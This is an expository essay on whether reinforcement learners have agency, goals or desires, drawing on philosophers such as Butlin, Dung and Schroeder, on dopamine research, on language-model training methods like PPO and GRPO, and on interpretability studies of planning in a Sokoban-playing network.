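Butlin starts from a theory by another philosopher, Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird happens to eat a red pellet, likes it, and learns to peck at red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. Dretske thinks this is enough to make the pecking an action and the bird an agent.

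Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns a probability to each category and receives the correct label, and the learning algorithm adjusts its weights to make the right answer more likely next time. After enough training, some pattern of activity correlates with photographs of pandas and causes the answer "panda", and training has preserved that causal link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it seems to perform a function, as a heart does, without pursuing any goal.

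Butlin's argument for a stricter test runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents pursue goals, so an agent must produce some of its outputs because of what they make possible later.
2. A system can learn to do this only if its outputs affect what it encounters next, and only if its learning method is sensitive to those effects and promotes success over a whole series of steps.
3. Reinforcement learning meets these requirements.
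4. Supervised learning, the method that uses correct answers, does not. AlexNet's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.
5. So reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not.

A small maze shows how reinforcement learning meets the requirements. Going left earns 1 and ends the run. Going right earns nothing but leads to a door, and opening the door earns 10. The program stores a value for each action, starting at 0, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. On its first trip to the right, the value of opening the door rises to 5, but the value of going right stays at 0. On the second trip, going right produces an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. Going left can never be worth more than 1, so the program now goes right, although that step has never earned a reward. A supervised learner could also learn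 to go right, but only if someone supplied "right" as the correct answer.

A program that only has to find the best of several slot machines fails Butlin's test for agency, because its choice never changes the situation it faces next. Many experiments in which animals choose between two levers have much the same structure, so success in them doesn't show that an animal is an agent in Butlin's sense, though it may be one for other reasons. Language models that have learned only to predict the next word of existing text also fail, since their predictions don't affect the text they see in training. Butlin notes that some language models then go through reinforcement learning, and this result doesn't cover them.

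The test also excludes a program that plans with a model its programmer supplied, because the program has not learned. This is hard to accept, because the test would count a table of noughts and crosses moves filled in by trial and error as an agent, but not a program that is given the rules and works out where each move leads. Butlin's reason is that the planner has little independence from its programmer. That is true, but independence seems different from the pursuit of goals.

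Butlin distinguishes this sense of "goal" from the one used in animal psychology. A rat that pressed a lever purely from habit could be an agent by this test if it had learned the habit in the right way.

### Two identical policies

Suppose a program learns by reward to find its way through a large maze, and its finished policy is a table with one turn for each junction. Engineers then train a second program to copy the first by showing it the turn listed for each junction. They stop both programs from learning further, and the two programs' tables are identical. According to Butlin, only the first program is an agent.

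The first program turns right at a junction because doing so has led to more reward later on. The second turns right because the answer key listed that turn. The key lists it because it is useful, but the second program's own learning took no account of its usefulness. Butlin compares this with a common view in the philosophy of biology, on which a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. If a history of selection can give a heart a function, a history of learning from consequences might give a whole system a goal, and so a standard by which its moves succeed or fail. Butlin accepts the odd consequence that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first.

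If someone mixed up the two files, no test could tell them apart, because both programs make the same turns in every maze and go wrong in the same way if the reward moves. Butlin's distinction may explain something about how the tables came to be, but it can't help anyone predict what either program will do. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead proposes a standard based on present abilities. By this standard, an agent can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A bare table of turns can't do that, so neither program qualifies.

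Butlin objects that accounts of agency based on what a system does when it acts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But a defender of these accounts could agree and say that the networks differ in how they learned, not in whether they are agents.

Goals are also hard to infer from present behaviour. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20°C". If every action earned zero reward, any behaviour would be optimal, so behaviour alone can't reveal which reward a system is pursuing. An observer must also decide what counts as adapting before saying whether a fixed policy adapts to its surroundings, since the policy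 produces different turns at different junctions but always the same turn at the same junction. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent always depends on choices like these, which they call arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, since some descriptions predict a system's behaviour much better than others, and the paper itself mentions usefulness as one possible way to choose.

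Whether a system acts for outcomes depends more on its present abilities than on its history. A devaluation test measures what a rat now knows and wants, so two rats with identical brains would get the same result however they had learned. History is still useful evidence because real copies rarely match in every possible situation. Two networks that agree on the training examples may work differently inside and behave differently on new ones.

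### Acting for reasons

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin starts from the assumption that there are several forms of agency, and argues that reinforcement learners in general have a minimal form. Those that use a model to search forward, by working out where possible actions would lead, have a more advanced one and can act for reasons. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, summarises the case for this, which comes down to four steps:

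1. A model-based learner represents which states follow from which actions, and how valuable those states are.
2. It uses this information to choose its actions.
3. Given the system's goals, the facts it represents count in favour of the actions it chooses.
4. To represent such facts and act on them is to act for reasons.

A program that turns left because it values cheese and its model shows cheese to the left has a reason for doing so. If a program instead stores only a high value for turning left, it does not represent that there is cheese to the left, which is the fact that would make the turn sensible.

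Dung accepts that such systems do something important, but thinks it is only what psychologists call goal-directed control. Philosophers usually require more for something to count as a reason. For example, the brain makes many calculations about where a hand will end up, which the person can't think about or become aware of. If any stored fact that guides behaviour were a reason, these calculations would count too. Dung therefore suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with each other and with different desires, and revise when new evidence arrives, and if it can also reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them.

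The point about hand movements weakens the last step of Butlin's argument. But the ability to reflect is a lot to demand. A rat that stops pressing for sucrose it no longer wants seems to have a reason to stop, whether or not it can think about that reason. Dung leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own without such sophisticated abilities.

Dung proposes that agency has five dimensions, and that the question of which of two systems is "more" of an agent may have no answer.

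| Dimension | What raises it | A system that has at least a little |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing certain states in many situations; choosing by the value of outcomes | A bacterium or a chess program |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | A game-playing reinforcement learner |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | A robot |
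| Planning | Having learned that some steps are useful for later ones; looking further ahead | A reinforcement learner |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | A human |

A system has the lowest level of goal-directedness if describing it as having a goal helps people predict or understand it. A chess program qualifies because describing it as trying to capture the queen helps people predict its moves, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because saying that it wants correct sums adds nothing. A learner with only stored action values reaches this level but not the high one, which is the standard animal psychologists use.

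This approach handles mixed cases well. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has little efficacy but scores highly on the other dimensions, and a single scale would hide that. The approach can also classify the noughts-and-crosses planner more sensibly than Butlin's test does, as a system with goal-directed control but little autonomy. However, it doesn't specify how much of each dimension a system needs to count as an agent.

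### Could a simple learner want something?

The psychologists' standard requires a desire as well as a belief. A devaluation test can show that a desire is gone, but not what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most common view among philosophers is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Dretske's, ties desire to reinforcement instead. He looks for one thing in the brain that underlies the actions, pleasures and thoughts people associate with desire, and identifies it as the dopamine reward system. He takes that system's essential output to be a kind of learning. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

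*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) repeats an example from Schroeder's later work with Nomy Arpaly. An inexperienced dancer steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, he desires the smile or something it signifies, such as her approval.

On this theory, a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about, even if it couldn't move or feel. A program that looks up stored values and can't plan could have desires too, but it would have to represent what it desires. For example, it desires cheese if it has a cheese detector that triggers the learning, but not if an engineer types in a 1 whenever it reaches some cheese and nothing in the program represents cheese. In the first case, the desire would be for cheese and not for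 the learning signal, so the theory doesn't support the idea that trained systems want reward itself.

It also seems to follow that a program loses its desires when its engineers stop it from learning, because nothing it detects can drive learning any more. Butlin holds that such a program is still an agent. Together, the two theories would imply that a game-playing program is an agent without desires once its training has ended.

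Critics say this abandons the ordinary idea of desire, which involves action and feeling. Schroeder can answer that science sometimes finds that a thing can exist without the features people know it by. *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises the more damaging objection that he confuses two meanings of "reward". In learning theory, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, while in ordinary speech it is something a person wants and has usually earned. A theory of the first doesn't necessarily explain what it is to want something. The review also argues that Schroeder ends up treating hunger as a desire for food merely as a means of keeping the body in balance, when a child reaching for a bread roll probably wants more than that.

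Pober also ties desire to the reward system, but to what it expects and not to the reward it receives. In Pober's example, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. He buys one, his mouth waters, and he finds it far too sweet. On Schroeder's theory, Homer never wanted the bar, because eating it produced no reward. He must have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar, and proposes that a desire is the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding, because desires have to move people before they get what they want.

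The theory of incentive learning gives Pober's version some support. According to that theory, a full rat keeps pressing the lever because it remembers the food as valuable, much as Homer bought the bar. But dopamine raises a problem for both versions, because it also helps rats learn that one neutral sound leads to another. So not everything that drives learning through dopamine is something an animal wants. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx separates what drives learning from what is wanted more completely, treating a reward signal as information about what is valuable to a system, not as what makes it valuable.

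### Does goal-directed just mean model-based?

People who work on AI safety have raised the same question about goals. In an online post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Shimi noticed that a standard textbook on reinforcement learning compares model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning to habit. Shimi asked whether this distinction captured what the researcher Rohin Shah meant by a goal-directed system. Shah had described two players of noughts and crosses who always make the same moves, one by working out the best move from the rules and the other by looking up each move in a giant table. Only the first seems driven by a goal.

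Shimi thought the two ideas were related but probably not the same. One of Shah's examples of behaviour without a goal was a robot that constantly twitches. That is not much like a habit either, because habits usually suit the situation in which they formed.

One commenter agreed that model-based systems are typically goal-directed, but said that powerful model-free systems usually seem to be too. The commenter gave the examples of AlphaStar, which plays *StarCraft II*, OpenAI Five, which plays *Dota 2*, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off, and described a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directedness. When Shimi asked whether the kind of model a system had was what mattered, the commenter described a program that solves simple mazes by always keeping to the right-hand wall. The program reliably gets out, so it looks somewhat goal-directed, but it is hard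 to find a model of the maze in it.

These examples show that behaviour can look goal-directed without a built-in model, but not that the systems meet the psychologists' standard. Someone can predict AlphaStar's moves fairly well by asking what would help it win. But if winning became undesirable, a player that only stored good responses would keep playing to win until it was retrained, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it. Some of these players may do more than store responses. "Model-free" describes how engineers set up the training, and a network may learn to plan without being given a model.

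Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think the field is partly to blame for such confusion (*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Researchers have a standard mathematical description of an environment, with states, actions and rewards, but none of an agent, which is usually treated as whatever solves the problem. Without a standard description of agents, they argue, researchers struggle to say precisely how model-based and model-free agents differ. They also criticise the habit of treating learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution, and want more attention paid to systems that keep adapting.

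Their third target is the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals can be thought of as maximising the total of some numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals must be like for this to be true. One condition is that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who thinks that happiness and justice cannot be measured against each other has aims that no single number captures. Abel and colleagues don't reject the hypothesis, but want researchers to notice what it rules out. Even where it holds, it shows only that a designer could write a goal down as a reward, not that a system trained on that reward will adopt the goal.

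The table below applies the main standards to three learners, assuming that each has learned from its own experience and is still learning, and that the planner also learned its model from experience.

| Standard | Stored-value learner | Successor-representation learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned to exploit the later effects of its outputs (minimal agency) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts for reasons, in Butlin's sense | No | Unclear: it stores where actions lead but does not search forward | Yes |
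| Acts on a belief about what the action brings and a desire for it | No | Yes, if it stores which outcome each action leads to | Yes |
| Has desires, in Schroeder's sense | Only if it represents what earns the reward | Yes, if what it represents drives its learning | Yes, if what it represents drives its learning |
| Dung's dimensions | Low goal-directedness, minimal planning | High goal-directedness, minimal planning | High goal-directedness, more planning the further ahead it looks |

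## How much does training a neural network resemble dopamine learning?

Many dopamine neurons seem to carry something close to a TD error, and engineers have trained neural networks with TD errors for decades. The closest match is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*. The program estimated its chance of winning from each board position, then computed a reward prediction error by comparing the estimate with what happened next. Backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, then adjusted the weights to make the estimates more accurate. The program chose the move that led to the position with the highest estimated chance of winning.

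TD-Gammon's approach gave disappointing results on other problems until 2013, when DQN, a network that played Atari games, made it stable. Language models mostly learn from reward in a different way, and some methods now in common use involve no TD error.

### Making rewarded actions more likely

A network can learn a policy directly, without first learning values. Its weights, θ (theta), determine the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in situation s. After an action earns a reward, the policy-gradient rule changes the weights:

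Δθ ∝ (R − b) ∇log π(a|s)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, ∝ means "is proportional to", R is the reward, and the baseline b is usually an estimate of the reward to expect. The last part, ∇log π(a|s), contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the log of the probability of the action just taken rises as that weight increases. The rule changes the weights to make the action more likely if the reward exceeded the baseline and less likely if it fell short, by an amount proportional to the difference.

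Suppose a program is equally likely to go left or right, the baseline is 0.6, and the learning rate is 1. The program has one adjustable score for each direction, and the gap between the scores sets the probabilities. If it goes left and gets a reward of 1, which is 0.4 above the baseline, the chance of going left rises to about 60%. If it goes left and gets nothing, the chance falls to about 35%.

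This rule is close to Thorndike's law of effect, and its R − b term, the reward minus a baseline, has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner error. The only information the rule uses about an action's outcome is how far the reward was above or below the baseline, so the network does not need to represent what the action brought about.

In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An answer of 500 tokens is a series of 500 actions. The score may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its only reward arrives with the last token (Nikulkov, 2026, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*).

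### Where a TD error enters

Actor–critic methods divide the learner in two. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. In the simplest version, the critic's TD error replaces R − b:

Δθ ∝ δ ∇log π(a|s), where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The same error trains the critic. *What is intelligence*, a book excerpt in The Transmitter, describes dopamine as a signal from the brain's critic that reinforces whatever the actor is doing.

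Suppose a critic gives a language model a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. A good first step raises the estimate to 0.7, a mistake lowers it to 0.2, and the final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. With γ = 1, the errors are 0.2, −0.5 and −0.2. They add up to −0.5, the final reward minus the first estimate, but each step is assigned its own error. The rule therefore makes the good step more likely even though the final answer was wrong.

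Nikulkov trained scoring networks to predict the final score at every token. When an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the prediction dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. Ordinary scoring networks learn only from complete answers, and they picked the better of two half-finished answers 48 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the largest network, Nikulkov's training raised accuracy from 60 to 89%.

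The best-known actor–critic method for language models is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Its actor usually learns from a mixture that can range from the TD error alone to the final reward minus the critic's estimate. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used mixtures between these extremes but trained the critic directly on final rewards. An actor–critic method can therefore have a critic that does not learn by TD.

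### One push for the whole answer

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares their scores:

push for an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

The push takes the place of R − b. With four answers, it works out like this:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Pushes |
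|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Critic-free methods give every token in an answer the same training signal, as *PS-PPO* (2026) notes. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and gets the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the rest of the answer. This should partly average out over many answers, because mistakes are more common in answers that fail.

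When all four answers are right, the model learns nothing from them, much as an animal learns little from juice it fully expects. Training also reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. But the mean score isn't a prediction, because the program can calculate it only after scoring all the answers, whereas a dopamine neuron's response depends on what the animal expected beforehand. The training signal also doesn't move from the reward to an earlier cue as training goes on, as the dopamine response did in the most striking feature of the monkey recordings.

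### What engineers use now

*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, from November 2026, reports that open-source developers largely stopped using critics after the company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. Critics took up memory, complicated the software and often gave unreliable estimates. Interest in them has since revived. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant choice for training models to reason, while Nikulkov describes PPO as the most common choice when the score comes from a network that has learned people's preferences. There are many variants, and *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes the field as fragmented. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) lists several, including one that adjusts for changes in the probability of a whole answer instead of each token. The largest companies publish few details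 of their training, so this account relies mainly on open research.

Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO usually did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO tended to match or beat it when each update used many. On long tasks that required typing computer commands, GRPO matched PPO only at about 2,000 attempts per update, the most the researchers tried. A single score gives little information about which of hundreds of steps helped, so critics may become more useful as tasks get longer.

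| | Dopamine in animals | Actor–critic training of a language model | Group-relative training of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal is | Roughly a TD error, perhaps with errors about other features of events | A TD error, often mixed with the final reward | An answer's score compared with the scores of other answers |
| When it arrives | Within a fraction of a second of a cue or reward | After the answer, with a separate value for each token | After the whole group of answers, with one value per answer |
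| What it changes | Connections between neurons, especially in the striatum | Potentially every weight in the network | Potentially every weight in the network |
| What was there before | Inherited circuits and bodily needs | Knowledge and tendencies learned from text | Knowledge and tendencies learned from text |

### What reward has to work with

The last row of the table probably matters most for goals. Before a language model receives any reward, it has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it about people trying to get what they want. Reward training changes the probabilities of things the model can already write. A newborn rat's learning starts instead from circuits that make it suckle, flinch and seek warmth.

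A language model has no bodily needs, so no reward can restore its balance the way salt does for a rat that lacks sodium. Its reward is a number that someone else chose to calculate, and it need not correspond to anything the model could detect, let alone anything it wanted before training.

Animals also keep learning, while companies usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. A rat that tastes food pellets on a full stomach may press a lever for them less from then on. A language model can respond to new information in a conversation, but it starts the next one without that information unless someone gives it a record. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) add in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that standard reinforcement learning usually assumes one objective and a fixed set of possible states, whereas organisms keep revising how they represent their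 surroundings. A worker honeybee, for example, moves from cleaning and nursing in the nest to foraging outside it as she ages.

A network with fixed weights can still learn in some ways. Botvinick and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Wang and colleagues used reward to train networks on a series of related tasks, such as choosing between options with different chances of reward. This training slowly adjusted the weights until the networks could learn new tasks of the same kind faster, without further weight changes, because their internal activity carried information from one choice to the next.

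### Byrnes and the steered brain

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, bases his theory of motivation on what animals inherit. *Two subsystems*, part of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* and last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex and striatum. Its outputs are of no use to the animal early in life and become useful through learning. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes specify. These circuits produce some reactions directly and send reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Differences in these circuits could explain how similar learning methods produce squirrels that bury nuts and people who seek status.

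The theory also suggests why the brain processes vision in two places. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Genes cannot wire the escape circuit to the cortical neurons that recognise birds, because learning determines which neurons those are, so the brainstem needs its own crude detector. Similarly, people want to get out of debt, but no inherited circuit can detect debt. Byrnes thinks such explicit goals develop from inherited drives together with concepts learned during life.

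Byrnes has withdrawn parts of an early post on dopamine, which now carries a warning about important errors. Byrnes has said that practically all of its neuroanatomy is at least partly wrong, and also rejects its diagrams of loops through the cortex and its explanation of where the "prediction" in a reward prediction error comes from. Byrnes still defends the idea that much of the brain learns from scratch and the post's reasons why a brain would need several training signals.

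Byrnes's current explanation, from the later series, is that a predictor in the striatum estimates how well things are going. Most of the time, each new prediction corrects the previous one, much as in TD learning. When the inherited circuits detect something important, such as pain or the warmth of a sweater, they override the prediction. Byrnes thinks the brain mainly predicts the next such override, whereas the standard theory assumes it predicts the sum of all future reward.

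*New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a summary of the series, makes the boldest claim, that every human desire, even for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The salt experiment supports part of this, because the rats came to value a taste they had only ever found disgusting. The claim about every desire is much harder to test, because almost any history could count as an indirect link to that reward function. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises the theory, but its author already held a similar view, having proposed since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers who connect neuroscience with AI study how reward changes the learner and almost entirely neglect what the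 brain counts as reward.

Byrnes does not conclude from the theory that reward-trained language models will have drives like an animal's. In another post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes discusses possible future systems that learn as brains do, with an actor, a critic and a model of the world, and describes language models as "profoundly different" from them.

### What would make the analogy work

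The argument from animals to networks runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals have goals.
2. A certain feature of animals produces those goals.
3. Some trained networks share that feature.
4. So those networks probably have goals too.

The second step needs the most support. The shared feature has to be what produces goals in animals, and the network must also have whatever else that feature depends on. For example, cats have both whiskers and goals, but nobody would expect adding whiskers to a robot to give it goals.

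The error signal probably isn't what makes a learner goal-directed. A TD learner can predict rain without pursuing any goal, and one that stores only values keeps working for food that has become disgusting. Rats that lost most of the dopamine in the outer striatum still acted for outcomes, though dopamine in other regions may have helped them learn what their actions brought. If so, goal-directed behavior depends on the knowledge that dopamine helps to build, and a network trained with a TD error may not build that knowledge. The group-relative rule also has no such error signal, although a network trained with it might develop something similar internally.

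There is better evidence for the role of architecture, meaning what a system can store and compute. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum can still learn to press a lever for food, but they keep pressing after the food loses its value. Intact rats with the same training and the same needs stop, so the difference must come from what their brains can do with the experience. A neural network has no dorsomedial striatum, but it might learn to do the same job with other parts. We can't tell from its wiring diagram whether it has, because the same general-purpose layers can hold a list of responses or a method for working out consequences.

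The environment can also favour one kind of control. Children who could always choose between two actions stayed goal-directed, while those who had practised one action at a time did not. Wang's networks probably learned to adapt because their tasks kept changing and no fixed response would have worked for long. But the damaged rats show that an environment can favour a kind of control only in a system capable of it.

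The traits an animal has before learning best explain which outcomes it wants. The rats learned which lever went with salt while they still found the taste disgusting, and a need for sodium later made them want it. A language model instead starts reward training with knowledge from text. That knowledge might already let it represent outcomes and how to reach them. If so, reward training could direct an ability it did not create. Experiments on rats can't test this, because rats never learn from millions of descriptions of other creatures' goals.

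Training a model on text does not show that it merely strings words together. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that a model trained to predict text need not be thinking about the next token when it answers a maths question, just as people shaped by evolution to reproduce don't think about reproduction all the time. Likewise, a reward can shape a network without being represented in it, so knowing that engineers trained a network with rewards does not reveal whether it has a goal or what that goal is.

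## Can a network learn to plan without being given a model?

Model-free training can produce a network that plans. The clearest case so far is a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. An earlier version of the idea came from research on dopamine.

### Learning with frozen weights

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described the networks that could learn new tasks with fixed weights. Each network was recurrent, meaning its activity at each moment fed into its activity at the next. At every step it received an observation, its last action and the last reward, and it produced an action and an estimate of future reward. During training, an actor–critic method slowly adjusted its weights.

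In the simplest task, the network chose between left and right. Each side had its own probability of giving a reward, which changed from one episode to the next. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on new pairs of probabilities. It tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem.

A simple example shows how activity can do the learning. Suppose one unit's activity, h, tracks how well the left side has been paying, and its fixed weights produce this rule after each choice of left:

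h ← 0.8h + 0.2r

Here r is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. If h starts at 0, one win raises it to 0.2, a second raises it to 0.36, and a loss then lowers it to about 0.29. The rule is the same as h ← h + 0.2(r − h), which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2. So the slow training that set the weights has in effect chosen a fast learning rule, and the network's activity carries it out. (A real network spreads the work over many units and can acquire more complicated rules.)

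The fast rule can differ greatly from the slow one. In another task, the chances of reward were steady in some periods and changeable in others. The frozen network gave each new result more weight in changeable periods, as people had done in an earlier experiment. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights.

Wang and colleagues then used the two-step task, in which a planner should switch its first choice after a rare path leads to a win. With its weights frozen, the network behaved like a model-based learner, although a model-free method had trained it. In a network that the researchers analysed in detail, the prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based learner (r² = 0.89) and did not separately match those of a model-free one. This makes sense because the error depends on a predicted value, and the prediction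 came from a network that had learned how the task worked.

Akam and colleagues had already shown that simple rules can imitate planning in this task. Wang and colleagues could rule out the simplest of these rules, but not the rule of inferring which place is currently better, so they built a harder test with 32 places, each with two exits. The layout never changed, but they shuffled the rewards in every episode, so that one place was worth 5, ten were worth 1 and the other 21 were worth −1. The network received the new rewards as part of its input, had five steps to process them, and then made its moves.

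The network came close to the best possible score on arrangements that were not in its training. It beat a program that took the shortest path to the largest reward, and another that used a successor representation. Its estimate of future reward also became more accurate during the five steps before it moved. The network can't have just stored a response to each arrangement, because there were over a billion possible ones, far more than the number of training episodes.

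### Why this might describe the brain

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why the brain seems to have two systems for learning from reward. One is the dopamine system. The other is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where neurons track recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option. Together, these prefrontal signals look like a complete learning process carried out in neural activity. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of how a task works, which conflicts with the common view that dopamine handles model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning. In one experiment, only one of two targets brought a monkey juice, and the targets sometimes swapped roles. Once the monkey had seen the change at one target, its dopamine response to the other changed immediately.

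The researchers proposed that, over many related tasks, dopamine slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex and the regions that work with it, including parts of the striatum. The activity of this trained network then does the fast learning within each task. If they are right, the brain's model-based control might itself come from model-free training.

The theory also offers another explanation for experiments in which silencing dopamine neurons makes an animal less likely to repeat a choice. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues gave the network the prediction error as an input and artificially altered that input. The network's choices shifted much as rats' choices had, although no weight changed, because the network used the signal as information about what had just happened. DeepMind (2018), the company where the researchers worked, emphasised that dopamine-like reward also conveys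 information about the structure of a task.

These simulations reproduce results that researchers already knew, and they omit many details of the brain. They also do not explain why people's choices in the two-step task look partly model-free. Training did not always succeed, either. One simulation copied a classic experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects for six trials, then got a new pair. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object hid the food. Only 14 of 50 networks matched this. The theory does make testable predictions. For example, disrupting phasic dopamine while an animal first learns such tasks should interfere with the development of model-based control.

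### Looking for plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from 250 million moves of model-free training. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates all these numbers three times before each move.

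Earlier researchers had found that networks of this design solve more puzzles if they have to wait before moving. That looks like planning, but a large collection of learned rules might produce the same improvement. Bush and colleagues therefore counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influenced what it did. They did not require a separate model of the world.

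The researchers looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict some fact from a weighted sum of a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would later push a box off it and which way. The probes used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, but they predicted far better than similar probes applied to the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

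The second requirement, evaluation, is harder to establish. In one level, the decoded plan first routed a box up through a corridor, although the player could not get below the box to push it. Over the next few moves, a longer route replaced that one. In other levels, the plan routed two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. When the researchers added a wall across an obvious route, the plan went around it. This evidence is mostly examples that the researchers interpreted, and they describe it as qualitative.

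A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers tested the third requirement by changing the information and checking whether the network's behaviour changed accordingly. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without intervention, the network chose the short way. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. They counted a success only if the network went the long way and still solved the puzzle. For comparison, they added random patterns of about the same strength.

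| Layer changed | Player's path: probe pattern | Player's path: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the network avoid it. Their success also varied greatly between patterns. The probe patterns still did much better, especially for the player's path, and the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour.

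The strongest evidence comes from giving the network extra time before it moved. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the network performed 15 extra updates, and the decoded plan predicted its later actions more and more accurately. They also designed 200 levels in which a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing the box straight onto that target would block the way to another box at the far end. The network solved none of these levels when it moved at once, but it solved the vast majority when it had to wait first. Adding the pattern for a suitable move to the network's activity partly made up for not waiting. If the network had only a fixed set of responses to the board, there would be no obvious reason for its play to improve while the board stayed the same.

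### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read a similar network's plan without probes. The network's channels hold one number per square, and many of them stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The weights between channels extend this activity one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, so they must encode where a push moves a box. This is part of a model of the world that engineers did not supply.

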